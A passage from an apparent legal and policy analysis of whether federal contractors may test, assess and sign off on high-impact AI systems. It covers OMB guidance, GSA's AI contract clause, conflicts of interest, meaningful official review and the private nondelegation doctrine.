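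One could object to the first premise that testing is just measurement, but a better objection is that all expert work involves value judgments. A tester decides how many cases are enough and how to treat ambiguous ones, and if that made the work inherently governmental, agencies could hardly hire an engineer. However, the definition of inherently governmental work covers only value judgments made in deciding for the government. Whether to test 1,000 claims or 2,000 affects how sure the agency can be of the system's error rate, while accepting one wrongful delay in every hundred claims affects who gets paid on time. The distinction is not always clear, though. Leaving out claims filed in Spanish to save time looks like a technical choice, but the agency may then deploy a system that fails those claimants.

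The second premise is false for most of the work. An impact assessment doesn't commit anyone to anything, and the FAIR Act normally excludes advice from its definition of inherently governmental functions. But the agency may not deploy high-impact AI until someone signs to accept the risk, and whoever signs commits the agency. That is true even if the agency could switch the system off the next day. OFPP lists both awarding and terminating contracts as inherently governmental functions, so a decision can commit the government even if officials can later reverse it.

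The third premise is the weakest. A contractor who repairs ambulances affects people's lives without executing any law, and an assessor might claim to do the same by checking a tool that somebody else will use. Whether the comparison works depends on the use. If an AI system sorts benefit claims, the error rate the agency accepts works much like a general rule for treating claimants, and setting that rule is part of executing the benefits law. If the system moves a robotic arm in a government warehouse, nobody is applying the law to anyone. OMB's definition of high-impact AI also covers effects on strategic assets, which may involve no private person at all. For uses like these, the argument has to rely on the second and fourth premises.

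On the fourth premise, M-25-21, privacy law, civil rights law and perhaps technical standards already constrain an official who judges an AI use, but they leave much to decide. In M-25-21, OMB mostly tells agencies what to examine and record. It set no maximum error rate, and it dropped the 2024 test of whether benefits outweigh risks. It does tell agencies to stop using high-impact AI if "proper risk mitigation is not possible", but it doesn't define "proper". Civil rights law rules out some options and leaves many lawful ones. An agency could make the fourth premise false by writing its own limits, and a contractor might then be free to decide within them.

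### A choice between two thresholds

A hypothetical example shows the limits of measurement. An agency receives 100,000 benefit claims, one per person, and 5 percent of them are improper. An AI system scores each claim, and the agency holds any claim that scores above a threshold until a caseworker checks it. A contractor tests two thresholds.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Improper claims caught, of 5,000 | 4,000 (80%) | 3,000 (60%) |
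| Improper claims missed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Proper claims wrongly delayed, of 95,000 | 3,800 (4%) | 950 (1%) |
| Share of held claims that are improper | 51% | 76% |
| Share of all claims sorted correctly | 95.2% | 97.05% |

Producing these figures is technical work. The contractor runs the system on a sample of claims that skilled caseworkers have already decided correctly, then counts the errors. Two competent contractors using the same sample and definition of "improper" should get about the same numbers.

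Choosing a threshold, by contrast, requires weighing one kind of error against another. Moving from A to B spares 2,850 people a wrongful delay and lets 1,000 more improper claims through, so B is better only if missing one improper claim is less bad than wrongly delaying 2.85 proper ones. If each improper claim costs the agency $600, B costs an extra $600,000, or about $210 for each person it spares. Whether that is a good use of public money depends partly on facts that a contractor could find out, such as how long the delays last and how many claimants would miss a rent payment. But someone who knew all those facts would still have to decide how much the delays matter compared with the money.

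The contractor can settle the question before an official sees it by choosing which metric to report. A looks better if the contractor reports only the share of improper claims caught, while B looks better if it reports only the share of claims sorted correctly. The second metric is also misleading, because a system that held no claims would score 95 percent. The figures in the table also don't show who is delayed, so the totals would be the same even if most of B's 950 wrongful delays fell on people with disabilities.

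Earlier design choices raise the same problem. Someone decided whether an honest mistake on a form counts as "improper", and someone chose the past cases the system learned from. If those cases came from old investigations, the system may have learned whom the agency used to suspect. In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), the legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argued that such choices about goals, values, risk and certainty amount to policymaking. They wrote that when agencies acquire machine learning through ordinary procurement, vendors make those choices with little public input or reasoned deliberation. They proposed that agencies follow administrative law standards for such choices and use designs that expose the value-laden settings.

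Their proposal requires more than the policy letter, which a well-informed official could satisfy by choosing B in private. But an agency can't hold a public deliberation on every setting in a machine learning system, because there are a great many and most make no noticeable difference to anyone. The agency needs technical help to find the few that change who gets hurt.

Contracts can at least let the agency adjust those settings. In M-24-18, OMB said that contracts for biometric identification should require a configurable minimum similarity threshold, so that the agency could change how closely two faces or fingerprints must match before the system returns a candidate. M-25-22 has no such provision. An agency that buys a system with a fixed threshold accepts the vendor's trade-off between missed and false matches, perhaps without knowing that the vendor made one.

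### If the agency sets a range in advance

Suppose officials decide that the system may delay no more than 2 percent of proper claims and must catch at least half of the improper ones. That rules out A and allows B. The contractor could then adjust the threshold within those limits, much as the letter lets contractors buy supplies at prices within a range officials have specified. The agency would also need to provide meaningful oversight, for example by having its own staff recheck a sample of claims each month and letting an official reverse any change.

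With an agreed range, officials make the reserved judgment earlier. They must still choose the 2 percent and the half, and understand what they are choosing. A 5 percent limit would allow both A and B, leaving the contractor to choose between 950 and 3,800 wrongful delays. Officials would still have made a decision, though a loose one, if they had seen those figures and found either acceptable, but the contractor would be making the policy if officials had picked 5 percent because it sounded small.

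A contractor paid a fee for every improper claim it catches has a reason to push the threshold toward the 2 percent limit, which would delay 1,900 people. In M-25-22, OMB tells agencies to consider carefully whether the metrics behind contract incentives fit the mission, and in a case like this they might not.

A range can also become outdated while the system stays within it. If the share of improper claims fell from 5 percent to 2 percent and B's error rates stayed the same, B would catch 1,200 improper claims and delay 980 proper ones. The system would still meet both limits, but 45 percent of the claims it held up would be proper, up from 24 percent. An official who approved the range before this change might well reject it afterward.

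Officials cannot set a useful range for some uses. A chatbot that answers open-ended questions from veterans poses the same difficulty as guard duty in a volatile area. Officials can set limits on the failures they have thought of, but someone will have to judge the others as they appear, and under the letter's reasoning that should be an official.

### The eight steps

The table applies the letter's categories to the steps in OMB's process. The last column covers cases where the agency depends on the AI for its core work.

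| Step | Inherently governmental | Closely associated | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests | Accepting the system on the basis of the results | Running the tests and reporting the results | Being able to check or repeat them |
| Choosing metrics and thresholds | Deciding which errors count and how many are acceptable | Proposing and calculating the options | Understanding what each setting changes |
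| Drafting the impact assessment | Adopting it as the agency's view | Research, analysis and drafting | Noticing missing harms and alternatives |
| Reviewing the assessment | Any decision based on the review | Technical advice to the reviewer | Having a qualified reviewer |
| Ruling a use not high-impact | The ruling | Legal advice and studies of how staff use the AI | Knowing how staff use the AI |
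| Accepting the risk | The decision and signature | Explaining the remaining risks | Understanding those risks |
| Waiving a practice | The finding and the waiver | Analysis of the risks | Judging what the waiver would expose people to |
| Stopping the system | Deciding whether to stop or continue | Monitoring, and shutdown under preset rules | Being able to work without the AI |

The nearest comparison for testing is inspection. OFPP lists inspection services as closely associated with inherently governmental functions, and the approval of federal licensing actions and inspections as inherently governmental. The comparison is imperfect because a license usually concerns what an outsider may do, while here the agency is judging its own conduct. Accepting or rejecting contractors' products, which is also on the inherently governmental list, fits purchased AI better, since concluding that a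 vendor's system has passed its tests comes close to accepting the product. If the vendor ran those tests itself, the agency also has to address the conflict of interest, and an obvious way is to hire a separate tester.

The reserved examples closest to setting metrics and thresholds are determining agency policy and approving contract documents that define requirements or evaluation criteria. In M-25-22, OMB encourages agencies to negotiate with vendors over quality assurance surveillance plans, which set out how the agency will measure a contractor's performance. This is sensible because vendors know which measurements are feasible, but an official has to approve the negotiated plan because the vendor helps decide how its own performance will be measured.

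Drafting an impact assessment resembles the policy analysis, feasibility studies and strategy options on the list of closely associated functions. One danger of letting a contractor draft it is that the contractor decides which harms to consider. M-25-22 reduces this danger by requiring an internal team of officials with varied expertise to identify potential risks before the agency seeks bids. The team should also help to produce an initial list. A contractor who later drafts the assessment can then at least start from the risks that officials identified.

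M-25-21 is stricter than the letter only on the independent review. Under the letter alone, a contractor could probably write the review comments, since contractors may evaluate bids as technical advisers or nonvoting members of a board. But M-25-21 requires a reviewer within the agency. OFPP took a similar view of the government's "independent" cost estimates, which must be the government's own final analysis even if contractors develop inputs for them.

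Deciding that an AI use is not high-impact falls between two listed examples. Giving officials legal advice is closely associated with inherently governmental functions, but determining how a policy applies is itself inherently governmental. The decision also depends on how officials use the AI in practice. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), the August memorandum on hiring, calls the inquiry "functional, not formal". If officials ratify the AI's output without reviewing the underlying record, the use is high-impact even if the procedure includes a review. A contractor could study this by counting how often screeners open an application before they reject it. The company that sold the tool would be a poor choice to do the study, because a finding of "not high-impact" would exempt its product from required testing.

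OPM also supplies sample wording for the ruling, in which the agency describes its workflow and names the official who makes the determination. In it, the agency also promises to revisit the ruling if tests or audits show that the review is not working as documented. That promise would be a useful safeguard, but agencies don't have to use the sample wording.

The decision to accept an AI use's risk is the one the tests most clearly reserve to officials. It commits the agency, OMB's rules barely constrain it, and it resembles several items on the list of reserved functions. Federal computer-security policy already reserves a comparable decision for government staff.

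Waivers are almost as clear, and M-25-21 already reserves them to the Chief AI Officer. The National Archives plans to grant them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. The reserved judgment is the finding that justifies the waiver. OPM's sample waiver includes both justifications that OMB permits, followed by "because" and a blank. A contractor may supply facts for the blank, but the officer has to judge whether they justify the waiver.

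The decision to stop a system can belong in either of the first two categories. The National Law Review reports that the VA's Chief AI Officer and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's chief information officer will have authority to suspend or end AI uses that lack the minimum safeguards. Waiting for an official could be dangerous if a system is failing quickly, and nothing in the letter prevents an agency from ordering a vendor to shut it down when errors pass a set level. M-25-22 already encourages contracts under which vendors return to an earlier version if a new one fails its performance standards. Where no such rule applies, the decision belongs to the agency, because stopping a system can also harm people. If the benefits system went offline, all 100,000 claimants might wait longer. An agency that keeps running a system after a serious failure is in effect accepting the risk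 again, even if no one signs for it.

### Whether safety findings are more technical than rights findings

An agency might accept all this about rights but still want to leave safety to engineers. Deaths and injuries can be counted, and hardly anyone disputes that they are bad. People disagree much more about when unequal treatment is unfair. Findings about rights also raise legal questions, such as whether a pattern of delays is unlawful discrimination. A contractor may advise on those questions but may not decide the agency's position.

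But the VA's suicide model requires the same kind of choice as the benefits example. A lower threshold finds more veterans at risk but also produces more false alarms. Clinical experts can tell the department how many people fall into each group, but their expertise can't determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more veteran at risk.

Some findings about rights are highly technical. For example, testing can show whether a face recognition system makes more errors with one group than another, though how large a difference to tolerate is a separate question. In M-24-18, OMB told agencies to have vendors submit such systems to the National Institute of Standards and Technology for testing where practicable.

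Safety and rights differ, if at all, in how much officials have already decided. Governments have adopted numerical limits in some areas of safety, and a contractor who checks a product against such a limit exercises little discretion. Numerical limits for fairness are rarer. This difference affects the fourth premise of the argument but not the first, so a safety finding with no adopted limit behind it should be treated the same way as a finding about rights.

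### When AI does the evaluating

AI tools, like contractors, could substitute for an official's judgment. US Special Operations Command told bidders on one contract that it might use AI to summarize their proposals and highlight strengths, weaknesses and risks. It said that government personnel would make all final judgments and that it would "not delegate decision-making authority to any AI tool". Burr's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, a law firm's commentary, objected that strengths, weaknesses and risks are essentially the entire basis for the award in competitions where the agency weighs quality against price. The same objection applies to an AI impact assessment, which consists largely of benefits and risks.

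The command also said it would not save the tool's output, which makes its assurance hard to check. According to Burr, a company claimed in a bid protest decided in January 2026 that an agency had relied on AI instead of its own evaluators, then dropped the argument, apparently for lack of information. *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (Robles, 2026) reported on a later lawsuit in which a company alleged that the Army had used AI inappropriately in awarding a contract.

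Vendors can also use AI to evaluate AI. Suppose a vendor tests a chatbot for veterans by having a second model grade 10,000 of its answers. Under the letter, the grading is still the contractor's work and still closely associated, whatever tool the contractor uses. But the instructions that define a harmful answer for the grading model set policy, just as a threshold does, so an official should approve them.

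Officials should also find out how often the grading model is wrong. If 250 of the 10,000 answers are harmful and the model misses a fifth of them, the vendor will report 200, or 2 percent, when the true figure is 2.5 percent. A chatbot that should fail a 2 percent limit would pass. A small spot check might not reveal the problem, because agency staff who read 200 randomly chosen answers from the 9,800 that passed would have about a 36 percent chance of seeing none of the 50 harmful ones.

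The agency may not know that a model did the grading. M-25-22 does not cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally, at its own option, to perform a contract. OMB leaves agencies to decide whether a contract should require disclosure of such use. An agency that pays for an evaluation of high-impact AI has a strong reason to require that disclosure, along with the grading instructions and a record of the individual grades.

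When AI scores job applicants and the certifying official cannot review how it arrived at a score, OPM considers the score likely to be a principal basis for the hiring decision, whether or not a person certifies it. By the same reasoning, if an official accepts the chatbot's risks because of a passing grade that nobody can trace, the grading model's output would be a principal basis for a decision that affects veterans' safety. The grading model would then itself be high-impact AI and need testing and an impact assessment. No agency appears to have taken that position.

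## When an official's approval is a real decision

An official can sign an AI impact assessment without deciding anything. The procurement tests allow only officials to accept risk, but that would protect very little if any signature were enough. OFPP recognized this problem in 2011 and described two ways an approval can fail, one based on what the official is able to do and one based on what the contractor has already done.

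### Rubber stamps and preempted decisions

In the Federal Register notice that published Policy Letter 11-01, OFPP said a contractor may draft the memorandum that supports a negotiated price, but an official's review of it must be "meaningful". Review is a "rubber stamp", OFPP wrote, if the government is "completely dependent on the contractor's superior knowledge" and can neither evaluate the draft independently nor consider alternatives to it. OFPP said the same of other documents that contractors write and officials must approve, which would include an AI impact assessment.

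Read literally, "completely" sets a low bar, since an official who understood one chapter in ten would not be completely dependent. The rest of the standard is more useful because it concerns what the official can do. The letter carries more authority than OFPP's replies to comments, and it supports the stricter reading. It requires employees who rely on a contractor's work to ensure that the agency's final action reflects "the independent conclusions of agency officials and not those of contractors". They must also examine more closely any reports, analyses and recommendations that could influence their own decisions.

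Contractors cause the other failure, preemption, when they leave officials with no real decision to make. Either failure can occur without the other. An engineer who receives a finished 200-page assessment the evening before launch has the skills to evaluate it, but the contractor has already preempted the decision. An official with no technical help who receives an early outline with three options still has a choice, but may not know which is best.

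Some commenters on the draft letter wanted agencies to ask mainly how much discretion officials retain, rather than how much the contractor has. OFPP agreed that this matters but kept both questions. For approvals, the commenters' approach is better, because a contractor can write the whole document without taking over the decision, provided that officials are able to analyze and challenge it.

### Conditions an agency can check

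Neither standard tells an auditor what to look for. The table turns them into six conditions.

| Condition | What to check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Can someone on the agency's staff explain how the tests worked and what they left out? | Every technical question goes back to the contractor |
| Time | Did the draft arrive early enough for questions and answers? | The agency announced the launch date before seeing the draft |
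| Access | Could staff query the system and see individual test results? | The reviewer saw only totals |
| A live alternative | Did the agency work out the cost of another course, such as a different setting or the existing process? | The existing process has already shut down |
| Power to refuse | Can the official say no, and does everyone know what happens next? | Nobody can describe what a refusal would lead to |
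| No stake | Would the reviewer, or anyone advising the reviewer, gain from approval? | The reviewer's adviser sells the system |

Most of these come directly from the letter, which warns about time pressure, requires employees who can disapprove the work, and tells agencies to address conflicts of interest. The need for access is a safe inference, because nobody can independently evaluate a test they cannot see.

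The official who signs doesn't have to be an expert. The letter calls for the conclusions of agency officials, so an official who relies on the agency's own engineers can meet the condition, if any are available. A second contractor hired to check the first will catch some errors, but someone in the agency must still be able to choose between the two contractors when they disagree.

Meeting all six conditions shows only that an official could have refused for a good reason. The official may still sign without reading the assessment. An official who depends on the contractor may also sign an excellent assessment, and the system will then be safe, but nobody in the agency could explain why. An agency's refusal rate is poor evidence either way, because contractors who expect tough questions will fix problems in advance. The changes made between the first draft and the signature are better evidence.

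### Two officials sign the same assessment

Suppose a contractor tests the benefits system from earlier, set at Threshold B, on 10,000 past claims, 500 of them improper. The contractor reports the same error rates as before, including wrongful delays for 1 percent of proper claims, and every figure is accurate. It recommends deployment and sends the same assessment to Lee and Ortiz, two officials at different agencies.

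Lee has an analyst, three weeks and the individual test results. The analyst sorts the 9,500 proper claims by language and finds that the system delayed 40 of the 500 filed in Spanish, or 8 percent, but 55 of the other 9,000, or 0.6 percent. Lee asks what it would cost to send Spanish claims straight to caseworkers without a score. She learns that bilingual caseworkers can clear a held claim within a day. After talking to the agency's civil rights lawyers, she concludes that a one-day delay is tolerable while the contractor fixes the problem, and signs without changing a word.

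Ortiz gets the assessment the afternoon before launch, and it contains only totals. The agency has already reassigned the staff who used to screen claims, and the one person who can explain the tests works for the contractor. Ortiz asks that person whether the system is fair and signs after hearing that it delays only 1 percent of proper claims.

The two files now hold the same assessment with the same kind of signature. Lee decided that the extra delays for Spanish speakers were acceptable, but Ortiz never knew about them. The contractor could have told him by including the breakdown, but he would still have known only about the harms the contractor thought to look for. If held claims start taking ten days to clear, Lee will know which of her assumptions failed, while Ortiz will have to ask the contractor.

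An agency could document the difference by filing Lee's questions, her analyst's breakdown and the cost of the alternative with the assessment. M-25-21 requires the file to include any comments from the independent reviewer, but a one-line comment would meet that requirement.

Senior officials sign things every day that they can't check, and no agency could function otherwise. But when a department head relies on the department's engineers, those engineers answer to the same department and must obey the same ethics laws, whereas Ortiz relied on a company that wanted the launch to go ahead.

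### When the vendor runs the test

Lee could see individual results because someone gave them to her. An agency that sends its test data to the vendor, as M-25-21 allows, has to know which version of the system the vendor ran, with what settings and how many times, and whether the vendor left out any cases.

Repeating a test and reporting only the best result can greatly raise a system's chance of passing. Suppose an agency will accept a chatbot only if no more than 20 of its answers to 1,000 test questions are harmful, and each answer has a 2.5 percent chance of being harmful. The chatbot should fail, but it has about an 18 percent chance of passing a single run. If the vendor runs the test five times and reports the best result, the chance of a pass rises to nearly two in three. The vendor has not falsified anything, and may think of the earlier runs as practice.

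A complete log would expose this, but M-25-22 requires verifiable results only "if practicable". An agency can also run its own new questions through the live system and compare the error rates. These tests won't show which past cases the system learned from, or whether the vendor tried and abandoned a safer design. The agency needs documents for that, and it has to secure its right to them before it signs the contract, while the vendor still wants its business. M-25-22 directs agencies to write contracts that let them evaluate a system regularly and that require notice before the vendor adds new AI features, but it does not specify which documents to demand.

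### GSA's contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many agencies buy through, tried to supply standard terms. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (552.239-7001), covered all kinds of AI systems. On request, contractors would have had to provide documentation of a system's logic, known biases, limitations and performance, and anything else the agency needed to complete an impact assessment under M-25-21.

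The government could also have run its own benchmarks at any time, on the system as its employees used it. The contractor would have supplied the tools, and the government could have kept the questions secret. This is much better than sending test data to the vendor, because the vendor can't prepare for questions it hasn't seen or choose among runs it didn't conduct. However, the right was to "automated assessments", which suit questions with answers a computer can score. They would reveal less about whether the system's summary misleads a caseworker who reads it.

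The draft also covered replacement models. An official approves the system that the agency tested, and the vendor may then retire it. Contractors would have had to make a reasonable effort to give agencies access to both versions for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. An agency would not have long in 15 days to repeat the tests, revise an assessment and get it reviewed.

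Companies objected strongly to the draft's scope, its ban on foreign AI components, the broad license it gave the government and GSA's use of informal rulemaking, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, a law firm's analysis. Eyre, Barbee-Garrett and colleagues (2026) noted in *AI for Government* that the draft did not define the "performance issues" that would let an agency suspend a system.

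GSA's second draft, in June, covered only large language models (LLMs) that process government data. It also exempted contractors from disclosing source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). An agency can measure a model's errors without its weights, so most of that exemption does little to hinder a review. The exemption for trade secrets is riskier, because a vendor might apply the label to its training data or testing methods, which a reviewer often needs.

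The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association of federal contractors, objected to the June draft in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It said that most contractors integrate or use a model that another company developed. They cannot see the model's architecture, training data or internal logic, and they cannot make the developer reveal them. The association therefore asked GSA to excuse contractors when a developer refuses to cooperate. This is fair to contractors but a problem for officials, because the company that writes the impact assessment may depend on the developer as heavily as Ortiz depended on the company. If Lee had asked why the system did badly on Spanish claims, the contractor might not have been able to find out.

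The association also found that the draft's data protections clashed with quality checks. The draft restricted human access to government data, including the model's outputs, and did not make clear whether a contractor's staff could read those outputs to check their accuracy, even if the government told them to. Another trade group, the Professional Services Council, complained that obligations for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were unworkable (PSC (2026)).

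GSA issued the clause at the end of September 2026 as a class deviation, with formal rulemaking to follow. Contracting officers could use it immediately and had to use it from October 19, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government kept its right to run automated assessments, and it may now suspend an LLM "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the performance issues. The final terms also include access to successor models, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post that recommends such terms to private buyers.

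Contractors must still provide documentation and testing methods on request, at least those tied to the administration's "unbiased AI principles". According to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, the Center for Democracy & Technology called the result a significant improvement, while the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw several provisions that could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

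For high-impact AI, the bigger problem is that the clause covers only certain LLM products. It applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent or another product in which an LLM is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A statistical model that scores benefit claims or predicts suicide from patient records is usually not an LLM, so an agency buying one would have to negotiate similar rights. The clause also doesn't normally apply to LLMs that contractors use internally, so a firm could use a chatbot to draft an impact assessment without being subject to it. Even when the clause applies, the right to suspend a system is of little use to an agency that has no other way to do the work.

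### Assessors with a stake in the answer

A contractor with full access to a system may still be the wrong one to assess it, because it built the system, sells a rival product, or hopes to win the contract to build the next version. The FAR calls this an organizational conflict of interest, which exists when a company's other activities or relationships could impair its objectivity, make it unable to give impartial advice, or give it an unfair competitive advantage. Under subpart 9.5 of the codified FAR, contracting officers must identify potential conflicts early and avoid, neutralize or mitigate significant ones before they award the contract.

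The FAR's more specific rules fit AI assessment poorly. An agency may not hire a company to evaluate offers (bids) from itself or a competitor without safeguards for objectivity. But a vendor that tests and writes up a system the agency has already bought usually does so under the same contract, and the rule does not clearly cover that work.

Another rule bars a company that provides "systems engineering and technical direction" for a system, without overall responsibility for developing or producing it, from later supplying that system or its major components. Systems engineering includes developing test requirements and evaluating test data, which resembles an AI assessor's work. However, the rule applies only if the company does substantially all of a longer list of tasks, including supervising the design, so it probably wouldn't cover a company that only judged test results. In that case,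 the contracting officer would have to rely on the FAR's general principle against conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment. An agency head or designee may also waive any of these rules in writing after finding that applying it would not serve the government's interest.

In a 2022 law, Congress told the FAR Council to update the conflict-of-interest rules, and the council proposed a rewrite in January 2025. The wider overhaul of the FAR could change the rules' wording again.

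Companies often propose a firewall between their testing and sales staff. That can protect a competitor's secrets, but the company as a whole still profits from a favorable finding. Disclosing the conflict of interest costs less than a firewall but may be worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested disclosure in an experiment published in 2005, in which advisers studied a jar of coins up close and then advised people who had seen it only briefly from a distance about its value. Advisers who earned more when the other person guessed accurately suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if their incentive was secret and about $24 if it was disclosed. People who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

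An agency is therefore better off hiring an assessor with no product in the market and barring it from the follow-on work. This will exclude some of the companies that know the technology best. In a small specialty there may be nobody left except an FFRDC or the agency's own staff.

### The precedent in environmental reviews

Federal agencies have decades of experience approving analyses that interested parties pay for or write. The National Environmental Policy Act requires them to study major actions that would significantly affect the environment, such as permitting a pipeline. Contractors have long drafted many of these studies, called environmental impact statements. Under regulations from 1978, the agency had to choose the contractor, and the contractor had to declare that it had no financial or other interest in the outcome. The agency then had to evaluate the statement independently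 and take responsibility for its scope and contents. A 2020 revision let the company seeking a permit prepare the statement itself, under the agency's direction.

Congress wrote that arrangement into the statute in 2023. Agencies must now have procedures that let a project's sponsor prepare the statement under the agency's supervision. Congress did not require the author to be disinterested, but the lead agency must still evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for its contents.

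Two changes in 2025 affected how well agencies can perform those duties. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality rescinded its government-wide regulations, so safeguards such as disclosure statements now depend on each agency's own procedures. Congress also let project sponsors pay a fee to shorten the deadline for an environmental impact statement from the usual two years to one. The fee is 125 percent of the expected cost of preparing the statement, or of supervising its preparation if the sponsor writes it. The money could fund the expertise agencies need to evaluate the statement independently, but the shorter deadline gives them less time to use that expertise.

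There is little evidence on how independent these evaluations are, and no one appears to have measured how often agencies change the substance of a statement that a contractor or sponsor drafted. The best-known inquiry concerned the Keystone XL oil pipeline, whose developer paid for the contractor that helped the State Department prepare the statement. Critics alleged a conflict of interest. In 2012 the department's inspector general found no improper influence by the company, but also found that the department's limited technical resources, expertise and experience had affected its review. The case shows that an agency can pass a conflict-of-interest inquiry and still have limited expertise, though one case can't show how typical that is.

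Environmental law has a useful rule that the agency is responsible for the contents of an impact statement, so it can't blame the author for errors. M-25-21 is less strict and doesn't require anyone to adopt an AI impact assessment as the agency's own. Agencies have also usually published draft environmental statements for public comment, so officials heard from people who knew the affected area and had no reason to please the sponsor. Officials reading AI impact assessments normally don't get such comments.

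### How far reviewers defer

Even a qualified reviewer may follow bad advice. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating that they believed came from AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20 percent of the time and the most experienced about 46 percent.

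Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. In a 2025 randomized trial, Qazi and colleagues gave six cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, and had them make diagnoses with help from a language model. Half the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for those who received only sound recommendations.

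Two other experiments published in 2025 concern rights. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI, and they were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. At the University of Washington, Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen job applicants with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose white and nonwhite candidates at equal rates. When the AI favored one group, participants favored that group too, in up to 90 percent of cases.

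People may defer to human experts as readily as to algorithms, which matters because a contractor's assessment usually names the people who wrote it. In three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no general tendency to follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert.

These participants judged single cases in minutes, whereas an official may have weeks to read an impact assessment and can ask colleagues about it. Officials probably defer less as a result, though the experiments don't show how much less. In both the experiments and most assessments, however, the reviewer sees somebody else's answer before forming one. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to disrupt this, such as making participants decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. These methods reduced reliance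 on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did, though participants liked them less.

An agency can apply the same idea with little extra work. Before opening the contractor's draft, the reviewer would write down the harms to look for, the groups most likely to suffer them and the error rates that would justify a refusal. This list could start from the risks officials identified before the agency sought bids. When reading the draft, the reviewer could first look for anything the contractor left out.

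## What the courts require, and who can enforce the limits

Suppose the system that Ortiz approved without understanding it delays a claimant's benefits by weeks. In court, the claimant could raise three separate legal questions. The first is whether the Constitution lets a private company exercise the power this one had. The second is whether the agency's authorizing statute lets it hand a decision to an outsider. The third is whether procurement policy, with its tests for inherently governmental work, forbids the contract.

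The Constitution, statutes and Policy Letter 11-01 can give different answers. Drafting an agency's testimony to Congress is only advice, so neither the Constitution nor most statutes would stop a contractor from doing it, but the policy letter reserves it for federal employees. Congress could pass a law that lets a private laboratory certify AI for an agency's use. That law would settle the statutory question and override the policy letter, but a court could still hold it unconstitutional.

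### Private power and the Constitution

The Supreme Court's leading precedent is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had let the producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal, together with representatives of more than half the miners, set maximum working hours for the industry. Similar majorities could set minimum wages in each district. A company in the minority had to accept terms its competitors had chosen or pay a heavy tax. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the power went to private persons whose interests might conflict with those of the businesses they regulated.

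Congress tried again in 1937. Under the new law, boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's authority. *The Fifth Circuit's Holding in National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association* (2025), a law review commentary, points out that the Court did so even though it regarded this sort of regulation as "necessarily a governmental function".

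Under the "private nondelegation doctrine", which courts draw from these cases, a private body may help exercise government power only if it is subordinate to an agency that supervises it. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine most recently in June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a case about a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. Telecommunications companies must pay a percentage of their revenue into the fund. Each quarter a private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, makes the projections that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses to calculate the percentage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The challengers argued that a private company was in effect setting a tax.

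The Court rejected that argument by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's summary of the holding in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, the FCC had kept all the decision-making authority and used the company only for non-binding advice. The Court considered the company subordinate because the FCC appoints its board, approves its budget, issues directives it must follow, and can review its actions afresh. The company also made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic".

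An AI assessor has less control over the outcome than the coal producers of 1936 had, but choosing harms and error rates still requires judgment. It is unclear how much that difference would matter to the Court. If an agency can reject the assessment, *Adkins* is a helpful precedent, because the boards in that case proposed prices for an industry, which certainly involved policy.

The constitutional test also seems easy for an agency to satisfy formally. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that had ruled against the FCC, complained that the FCC adopted the company's figures with hardly any changes. But the Supreme Court found it enough that the FCC had a chance to review the projections and revise them if needed. By that standard, Ortiz's approval would probably be constitutional because he had the authority to refuse, but the procurement standard of meaningful review requires more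 than that authority.

Some lawyers deny that the doctrine exists. In its brief in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, the Reason Foundation argued that the Supreme Court has never held delegations to private parties to a stricter test than delegations to public ones, and that the decisions which seem to apply one rest on other grounds, such as due process. *Carter Coal* gives this some support, since the Court invoked the Due Process Clause there. But when the justices decided *Consumers' Research* in 2025, they asked whether the company was subordinate, so a lower court would be unwise to skip the question.

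### The horseracing cases

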